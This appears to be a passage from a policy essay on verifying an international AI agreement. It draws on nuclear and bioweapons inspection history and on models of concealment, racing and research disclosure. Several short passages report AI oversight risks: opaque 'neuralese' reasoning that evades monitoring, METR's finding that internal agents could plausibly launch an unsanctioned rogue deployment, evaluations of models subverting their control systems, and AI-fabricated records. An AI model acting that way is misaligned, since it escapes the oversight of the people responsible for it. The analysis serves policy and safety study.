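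In a transcript published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the senior IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that South Africa had melted the bomb material into ingots and presented hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium for inspection. Inspectors could confirm the declared figure by weighing and testing the ingots. But to judge whether the declaration was complete, they had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had ever produced.

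They used the fact that enrichment does not create uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. It only concentrates it, so the amount entering a plant should equal the amount leaving it:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 71.1 kilograms of uranium-235. Its owner declares 50 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 45 kilograms of uranium-235. The owner says the other 9,950 kilograms came out as depleted uranium with 0.2 per cent uranium-235, which accounts for another 19.9 kilograms. The remaining 6.2 kilograms of uranium-235 is missing and could be in a secret stock of bomb material. But if the depleted uranium really averaged 0.26 per cent, it would contain nearly all of the missing 6.2 kilograms. Small errors in old measurements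 of depleted uranium can therefore lead inspectors to suspect a hidden weapon that doesn't exist or to miss one that does.

The IAEA's first calculations showed apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains how its team investigated the more important one, at the pilot plant that made the bomb material. The team examined thousands of operating records, including those from shutdowns, and questioned the staff. Technical reports written during the plant's lifetime described chemical losses peculiar to its process, which had reduced its output. With this information, the discrepancy shrank to within the normal uncertainty of such records. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and found the declared amount consistent with that estimate.

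South Africa gave the team unusually good access. It let them into every facility they asked to visit, including some not on the government's own list, and issued a standing invitation to sites connected with the old programme. The IAEA had made 22 inspection missions by September 1993. Interviews and transfer records helped the team confirm that the bomb material had returned to civilian control.

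South Africa had nevertheless destroyed most of its classified weapons documents in the week before the announcement. Nobody had kept records of the dismantling of the first device. There were also no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) reports that the discrepancy at the second enrichment plant was still unresolved in 1993 and that work on the plant's output continued. South African History Online notes that some independent researchers still question whether South Africa fully disclosed its production of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA said only that the records were "consistent with" the declaration and that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities.

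The IAEA team itself recommended destroying the remaining archives after three months, along with any drawings that would help someone build a bomb. This was a sensible precaution against proliferation, but it left later investigators with less to examine.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments responsible for its official texts. The convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, whose institutes also did real pharmaceutical research. The usual estimate of the programme's peak workforce is around 60,000, though this relies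 heavily on accounts from former insiders.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question in a 1994 article in *Science*, which showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. They could do the fieldwork only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

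From 1987, parties to the convention exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union named some relevant sites in its declarations but presented the work there as legitimate. In 1992 Russia acknowledged on a new form that an offensive programme had continued until March of that year. British and American officials considered the account badly incomplete, and decades later the United States was still complaining in its compliance reports that Russia had not documented what became of the programme.

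Most of what Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had supposed. His information led to a British and American visit to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied any offensive work. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992.

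In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a wider series of visits, known as the trilateral process, which would begin with non-military sites and move on to military ones. British and American teams visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited pharmaceutical plants in the two Western countries. The governments then failed to agree on terms for military sites, for reasons that would also apply to an AI agreement, and the process lapsed before any military site was visited. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, analysed the failure in a 2002 essay on its lessons for verification. The exemption for classified AI research discussed earlier would likewise limit inspectors to civilian work.

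The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Suppose the programme had an average of 30,000 workers and ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik became the first insider to reveal it properly. That is one report in 450,000 person-years, or roughly two per million workers per year. The earlier calculation for covert AI projects assumed a rate about a thousand times higher. At the Soviet rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure in any year. This is a crude estimate, since many workers knew little about the purpose of their work and few could travel abroad. AI researchers today move and communicate much more freely, but a government could restrict those on a secret project.

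### How AI research compares

| Case | Physical material to count | Motive to co-operate | Access beyond declared sites | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Imports such as growth media; only remnants of the weapons | Wanted sanctions lifted, but also wanted to keep some capability | Broad legal rights, often obstructed before 1998 | Suppliers, aerial photographs, a defector |
| South Africa | Uranium | Strong, as it had already given up its bombs | Every site inspectors asked to see | Few, but physical laws limited what the records could hide |
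| Soviet Union and Russia | Very little, since a small culture can be regrown | Weak | Some civilian sites and no military ones | Defectors and the Sverdlovsk outbreak |
| AI agreement between rivals | Chips and electricity, but not ideas | Mixed, as each side gains from the other's honesty | Whatever the parties negotiate | Chip suppliers, staff, intelligence agencies |

Compute is the part of AI most like South Africa's uranium. Inspectors can compare the chips a factory made with the chips they have found, and a data centre's available computing time with the time recorded in its logs. The efficiency of training runs complicates this accounting, as the measurements of depleted uranium did in South Africa.

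Research itself has no such balance. Uranium-235 that goes into a secret bomb has to be missing from somewhere else, whereas a company can copy an algorithm to a hidden site and still have the original. AI research is closer to biology, where a scientist can start again from a single vial. In both fields, much legitimate work also uses the same tools as banned work. UNSCOM had to monitor 79 biological sites in Iraq, including universities, breweries and dairies, and an AI inspectorate would have to monitor many more.

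An AI agreement would have an advantage over all three cases, because record-keeping could begin on the day it took effect. Each entry could be hashed as the work was done, so that later changes could be detected. Inspectors in Iraq and South Africa had to reconstruct work that had finished years earlier. The South African records were persuasive partly because staff had written them to run a plant, long before anyone expected inspectors, and because thousands of them had to be consistent with one another. Ordinary engineering records at an AI company could be persuasive for the same reasons. But AI systems can now write thousands of consistent false records with little effort, so old logs without hashes deserve less trust than South Africa's records did.

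That makes the starting date a weak point. A government with a secret project might close it before joining, delete the models and say nothing, much as Iraq did in 1991. If evidence of the project surfaced later, the government could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring parties to declare past secret projects, keep the training logs and let inspectors watch any weights being deleted. Inspectors would still have to trust, to some extent, that no copy existed elsewhere. If some of the logs were dangerous to keep, as South Africa's bomb drawings were, both sides could seal them rather than destroy them.

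The comparison is least encouraging on motive and access. South Africa had decided it no longer wanted its weapons, and Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. The United States and China would join an agreement while still competing, and neither would accept the rights the Security Council gave UNSCOM. Each would presumably want to preserve some of its lead, or its chance of catching up, so Russia in the trilateral process is probably the nearest precedent. More inspectors would not make up for poor co-operation. Blix told the Security Council in March 2003, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

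How long a programme stays hidden also matters. Iraq took more than four years to admit to an offensive biological programme, even under sanctions and with inspectors in the country, and the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for about 15 years. Plan A estimates that a covert AI project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, inspectors as slow as UNSCOM might still find it in time, but inspectors who took as long as Western governments did to learn about Biopreparat would not. Even four years could be too long if the hidden stock of chips were larger, or algorithmic progress faster, than Plan A assumes.

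## Testing whether disclosure removes the gain from a secret breakthrough

Iraq hid its weapons programmes because it expected to gain by keeping them. Supporters of full disclosure hope to weaken that motive in AI. If every discovery were soon shared with everyone, companies and governments would have less reason to race for dangerous discoveries or to hide them, and slow inspections would matter less. This argument works fairly well for companies whose research is in the disclosed record, but it is much weaker for a state that keeps a project out of that record.

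### How publication is meant to slow the race

In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo presents total research transparency as an alternative to AI projects hoarding secrets for competitive reasons. A company invests in better algorithms because they give it a product that its rivals cannot match. If it had to publish each algorithm immediately, its rivals would soon have the same product. The company would pay for the research but keep little of the advantage, so it would presumably do less research. Its rivals could also worry less about being overtaken, because they would see any serious attempt.

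Plan A's main example is a change in how models reason. Today's leading models work through a problem in a "chain of thought", a series of notes in ordinary language that people can read. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, explained on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that a model could instead pass arrays of internal numbers from one step to the next, which researchers call "neuralese". This might make models considerably more capable, but they would be harder to monitor and control. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, yet each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. Under total research transparency, a company could safely choose not to study it, because it would see a competitor's attempt and could copy anything that worked.

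Plan A predicts that the incentive would return under filtered transparency, because a company could then keep its results from competitors. A company that had already invested in neuralese might also try to persuade its government that the method was less dangerous than it sounded.

Evidence about current practice is limited, but according to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR that they did not use neuralese architectures. They have avoided these architectures even without full disclosure, either because they value readable reasoning or because neuralese does not yet work well enough. In the second case, they will stop avoiding it when it improves.

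Suppose someone then published a form of neuralese that halved the cost of running a model. No company could keep the saving to itself, but any company that refused to use the method would have to charge more than its competitors. Disclosure would have removed much of the reason to race for neuralese, but it would also have given neuralese to everyone, so governments would still need to ban it.

### What a discoverer keeps

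One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the plan overstates how much publication would discourage research, because it neglects first-mover advantage. If each month's lead over competitors were worth $200 million to a company, a secret discovery that gave it a six-month lead would be worth $1.2 billion. If publication cut the lead to one month, the discovery would still be worth $200 million, and the company would pursue it if the research cost less than that. Disclosure would therefore stop only the more expensive projects.

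Nobody knows how long the lead would be. Competitors would have to notice the discovery, test it and train a new model, and the large training run described earlier took 68 days. They could start early, however, because they would see the discoverer's experiments as they happened. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of agreements like Plan A, assumes that knowledge spreading from the leader closes about 11 per cent of the gap in capability each month. At that rate, half the gap would remain after six and a half months if the leader stood still and the follower did no research of its own. Gan fitted the rate to a scenario rather than measuring it, and full disclosure would presumably raise it. But a short lead may become more valuable. If AI made research five times faster, a company one month ahead would have a lead equal to five months of research at today's pace.

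Competitors also need enough compute to use what they read. Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, told Reserve that the United States has five or six times as much AI compute as China and may have about ten times as much by 2029. Larsen sees this as the basis for a bargain in which China would catch up on algorithms while the United States kept its lead in hardware. He also guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI-driven research five to six times faster. If so, even if both countries read about a discovery on the same day, the United States could do in two months the research that would take China nearly a year. Planned Obsolescence expresses more doubt that the hardware lead would survive, because Plan A would also restrict competition over compute.

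This imbalance affects what each side would most want to hide. A method that greatly reduced the need for compute would be very valuable to China as a secret. If China published it, the United States would benefit too and would have more chips to run it on.

Plan A estimates that about a third of algorithmic progress also stays with its discoverer after publication, though this estimate is about leaks to covert projects, and open competitors might learn more. If algorithms become three times better each year, a discoverer that kept a third of that progress to itself could pull ahead of its competitors by a factor of about 1.4 every year (the cube root of three, because improvements multiply).

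The podcast's host, Reserve's chief executive Nevin Freeman, had a different objection, that publication might speed up research. Many AI researchers enjoy finding better methods, and would enjoy it more if the whole field knew who had found them. Freeman had been surprised by how many papers DeepMind published in its early years, and thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had to allow publication to attract good people. Full disclosure would give researchers at very rich companies the same rewards academics get, and let them all build on each other's work. Freeman therefore expected faster progress unless governments banned particular lines of research.

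Dean found this plausible, and agreed in the Reserve podcast that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation, since transparency could not do enough. Dean also expects the regulation to be extremely hard to do well, because governments would have to judge the safety of each line of research while allowing for possible covert projects and the chance that the deal would soon collapse.

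Dean's concession is consistent with Plan A, which always included limits on algorithmic progress. But a government that adopted the disclosure without the limits might speed up the research it wanted to slow down. Larsen also opposes publishing American research without a deal, because the United States would give up a large advantage, get nothing in return, and bring its competitors closer.

### When hiding pays

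So far the discoverer has had to publish. A government with a hidden laboratory has a choice, and a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *G* be what the government gains if it keeps a discovery secret and nobody finds out, and *g* what it gains by disclosing it. Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects the secret, in which case the government loses *G* and pays a penalty *S*. Hiding pays if

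(1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* > *g*

or, rearranged, if *p* is less than (*G* − *g*)/(*G* + *S*).

If a useful but ordinary improvement has *G* = 100, *S* = 200 and *g* = 10, a government is better off hiding it only if the chance of detection is below 30 per cent. If the discovery could give its owner lasting military dominance, so that *G* is 10,000 and the other values are unchanged, the government is better off hiding it until the chance of detection reaches about 98 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Inspectors of modest ability can deter a government from hiding ordinary secrets, but almost no inspectorate could deter it from hiding a decisive one if the penalty stayed fixed.

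A heavier penalty would help. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the penalty for hiding the decisive discovery would have to rise from 200 to nearly 10,000, about as much as the prize. The government would also have to believe that its rival would impose the penalty.

In this calculation, *p* has to be the chance of detection before a government secures its advantage, since after that it may not care who finds out.

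Full disclosure reduces *G* for a small secret, because thousands of researchers working from the same record may soon find and publish the same thing. But it may increase *G* for a large secret, because a government with a covert project would have its own discovery plus everything its rival had published, while the rival would have only what was published.

A government might also decide that a decisive secret breakthrough is not worth having. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and examines when each choice is in a state's interest. It builds on work by Katzke, Futerman and Young, who regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose that building a superintelligence in secret gives a government a 60 per cent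 chance of gaining 10,000 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster and losing 20,000. The expected gain is minus 2,000, so the government should not build it even if nobody would ever find out.

A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion was not reassured by this kind of argument. The participant argued that governments that feared AI more would agree on a lower limit for its capabilities, and that each could still gain power by exceeding it. This seems right for small breaches, which may add little danger but give a considerable advantage. Fear should be more effective at deterring a leap to superintelligence, provided that both governments are really afraid.

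A government could also leave the agreement openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an agreement relying only on verification may become unstable if states think they would gain from a sudden exit. The first to leave would improve its chance of winning the race, although both sides would lose the agreement's protection. Full disclosure would help because both would restart with nearly the same methods. The first to leave would still benefit from any preparations its rival had missed, and from any advantage in chips.

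### What a covert project learns from everyone else

A covert project could learn from the disclosed record without adding to it. As Dean explained to Reserve, it could wait for open researchers to run the experiments, copy the algorithms that worked, and use its own chips for the final training run. Dean thinks a leading company probably uses about half of its compute for research and development, and a smaller share for final runs. The covert project could therefore avoid much of the research needed to find out what works.

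The size of this benefit depends on how fast open research advances and how much of it leaks. Suppose that open algorithms improve threefold a year. After five years, they get 243 times as much from the same chips. If 67 per cent of that progress leaks, measured on a logarithmic scale because improvements multiply, the covert project's algorithms improve by a factor of 243<sup>0.67</sup>, or about 40. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress and for the leakage that Plan A guesses for each regime.

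| Yearly improvement in open algorithms | Open developers after five years | Covert project, 67% leaks (total research transparency) | Covert project, 47% leaks (filtered transparency) | Covert project, 14% leaks (researchers sealed in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | about 2,200-fold | about 220-fold | 5-fold |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | about 40-fold | 13-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1.7-fold | 16-fold | 6-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
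| 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold |

The calculation understates the danger by assuming that the project makes no discoveries of its own, but overstates it by assuming that leaks arrive immediately and that every leaked method works on a small stock of chips.

In every row the covert project falls further behind the open developers. With threefold progress and 67 per cent leakage, open algorithms end up six times better than the project's. But the project still becomes much more capable. With a 40-fold improvement, the 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in Plan A's storyline could do what 20 million could have done at the start, when 20 million was a tenth of the world's total. Larsen estimates that a leading AI company today has about a tenth. With no additional chips, the covert project would thus have grown from a minor laboratory to being as capable as a major company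 was at the time of signing.

The top row is plausible. Dean told Reserve that algorithms may currently be improving about tenfold a year, though the figure is very uncertain. Dean said that after five years at that pace, even 0.1 per cent of the world's compute could be "very scary", and governments might have to worry about large numbers of consumer devices working together. Dean proposes keeping algorithmic progress slow and, if that fails, looking harder for hidden chips or considering ending the deal.

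The bottom row shows how much slowing open progress would help. If regulators held it to 1.2-fold a year, even the leakiest regime would give a covert project less than a twofold improvement in five years. But that pace is six times slower than threefold a year. The participant in the AI Futures Project discussion who imagined the Indian dataset paper doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two, because they would have small staffs, busy leaders and many other complaints to handle, and the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. At half the threefold pace, algorithms would improve about 1.7-fold a year, and the covert project would still gain sixfold under total research transparency.

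Sealing researchers in would affect the covert project almost as much as a sixfold slowdown, but few researchers would agree to it. A government that doubts it can achieve either should probably choose filtered transparency and slow research as much as it can. If research runs at half the threefold pace, that combination limits the covert project's gain to less than fourfold.

### Knowing how close a rival is

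Disclosure also shows each side how far ahead or behind it is, even if neither copies anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge could intensify a race.

In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so careful teams are slower, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

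When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader can afford a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, and any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 per cent risk. The paper's formulas give these average risks for two teams:

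| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases, but a government cannot choose to be ignorant of its own laboratories, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Making capabilities public raises the risk in the first case, where the rivals are bitter, and lowers it in the second, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more.

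Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption by adding a decisiveness parameter, which sets how reliably the leader wins. In their formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 98 per cent of the time if it is 20. When information is public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover a narrow one cut back drastically on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public information is usually safer than private.

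The Manhattan Project illustrates how disclosure might have a calming effect. The United States pursued the bomb partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

It is hard to tell which kind of race AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because states then know how to turn resources into progress. That describes AI quite well as long as larger versions of known models keep improving predictably. A race to find an entirely new kind of algorithm would depend more on luck. Full disclosure might make the race more decisive, because if everyone has the same methods, the side with more compute can be fairly sure of winning.

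These models also assume that each side freely chooses its own safety level, whereas an agreement would set minimum standards and use disclosure to check them. The danger they describe therefore applies mostly to a breakdown of the agreement or to risks that its rules did not cover. In that situation, disclosure would already have narrowed the gap in methods and let both sides see how narrow it was.

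*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that verification will reduce the pressure to race while nobody is close to success. But even with perfect information, a country that sees its rival about to deploy a decisive system may rush out an unsafe one of its own to avoid losing everything. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an arrangement to share the prize. The calculation about hiding shows how much might have to be shared. With *G* at 10,000 and *S* at 200, raising the gain from disclosure from 10 to 1,000 lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence only from 98 to 88 per cent. Raising it to 5,000, half of the prize, lowers the rate to 49 per cent. Publishing algorithms would share part of the prize, but most of it would probably still go to whoever had the chips.

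### Trading discoveries for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader and a laggard that are both pursuing a transformative form of AI. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it offers the laggard an older one, and in return the laggard gives up its own research. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without developing it, the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out untested ideas.

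The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing knowledge can work better than giving money. If the leader paid in cash, the technological gap would widen until the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and might refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough that it can still threaten to catch up.

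But when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. The bargain can sometimes hold even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example if success is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful.

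The leader in this model gets restraint in return for sharing knowledge, but it keeps its most recent discoveries and never shares the last one before success, so the model supports full disclosure less than it first appears to. Under total research transparency, the leader would publish everything immediately, and the gap in algorithms would shrink towards the size at which the laggard is most tempted to race. The leader also could not punish a cheat by withholding research, because the cheat could read the public record. Sharing research only with the parties to the agreement would preserve the threat of withholding it, but would sacrifice the public scrutiny that Plan A values most.

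Gan describes a related problem in terms of time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had paused, because the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's research, and that source runs out as the gap closes. A country that only copies can therefore approach the frontier but not pass it. But the world keeps adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed its own research could cover the same distance faster with each year that passes. After two years, the follower would need less than six months.

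As this time gets shorter, each side has to monitor the other more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan calculates that the agreement in the example could last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and verified safety research by both countries would extend it from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so they shouldn't be used to decide whether to sign a treaty.

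In general, making the two countries more alike probably leaves less time to respond to a secret advance. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Full disclosure would make the countries' algorithms more alike, which should also shorten the time to respond. But disclosure would also make monitoring cheaper inside declared data centres, and nobody has yet estimated which effect would be larger.

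### The case for restricting publication

If open research helps covert projects and leaves rivals almost level, the parties might do better to jointly keep it secret. The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion who wanted security clearances for researchers made the fullest case for this. The US government has restricted what experts may publish about sensitive military radar since the Second World War, and its rules on nuclear weapons are even stricter. The critic took this as evidence that limits on publication can last for decades.

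The critic also argued that AI has advanced mostly because researchers shared their results freely. The leading example is "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that described the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models. Freeman used the same history to argue that openness speeds research. If they are right, restricting publication would slow algorithmic progress for everyone, including covert projects, which would have less to copy.

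One country could not do this alone. The critic conceded that if the US government only kept knowledge from foreigners, other governments would invest more in their own research. The proposed exchange of officials between laboratories would therefore let the two governments share what they kept from everyone else.

Another participant, apparently Lukas Finnveden, whose comments Kokotajlo praised, asked how such a deal could stay stable once both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence and either could run it in secret. In the earlier calculation, *G* would then be enormous and *p* very small.

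Finnveden considered two answers. Both governments might be so convinced of the danger that each would refuse to run the algorithm even if the other might be running it. This is possible but requires much more conviction than signing the original deal, when each could still check on the other. Or supporters might accept that someone would eventually run the algorithm, and value the restrictions only for the delay. The critic gave roughly the second answer. Keeping the algorithm to two governments would be better than publishing it, but the critic still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent.

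Full disclosure does not solve Finnveden's problem either. Both governments would still have the algorithm, and so would every company, criminal group and hobbyist who could read the paper. Restricting disclosure is clearly better for keeping the algorithm from these smaller groups, but it would also weaken public scrutiny. The choice again depends largely on how much compute further progress will need.

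Several participants preferred to control hardware. One suggested letting algorithmic research continue while restricting the supply of compute enough to slow progress anyway, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. Another proposed that governments destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them. One of Plan A's authors thought this might be as good as the plan or better, but said that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would give a state little advantage in a world full of data centres, could give it a large one if those data centres had been dismantled.

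## Getting from today's partial disclosures to full disclosure between rivals

Two governments would have to start from what companies already disclose, whether they chose to publish AI research or to restrict it together. As of December 2026, that is mainly conclusions and summary figures, and the companies decide most of the content.

### What companies disclose now

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results of the study that Cotra helped lead, the broadest exercise so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

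The companies could not veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. METR also mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. Inspectors from a rival state would have less reason than METR to be tactful, but companies would also have less reason to help them.

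In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic had a broader right, to redact any non-public information, over an assessment that METR published in November. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable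 commercial objection that would apply to much of what full disclosure requires.

Summaries can also mislead without being false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

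Companies' own measures of research automation are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that jump comes from a change in what the company counts rather than a change in the work.

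Even one outside reader with the underlying data can catch mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the programme the company announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment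 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Still, few whistleblowers would use a channel that involves their employer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, but falls short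 of Altman's promise.

State laws require less than these voluntary programmes provide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which would do little to deter a company from concealing a valuable discovery. Neither law requires companies to publish their code or experiments, so a foreign government could learn from these documents what had gone wrong at a company but not how far its research had advanced.

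### What OpenAI's loss data reveal

OpenAI disclosed far more about its progress on 22 November 2026, when it published its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For a test text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all the tokens

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also use perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

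*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent.

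The data also showed outsiders where earlier progress had come from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, so nearly all the improvement between them must have come from later stages of training. The chart also included an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2. A rival government would want to know both facts.

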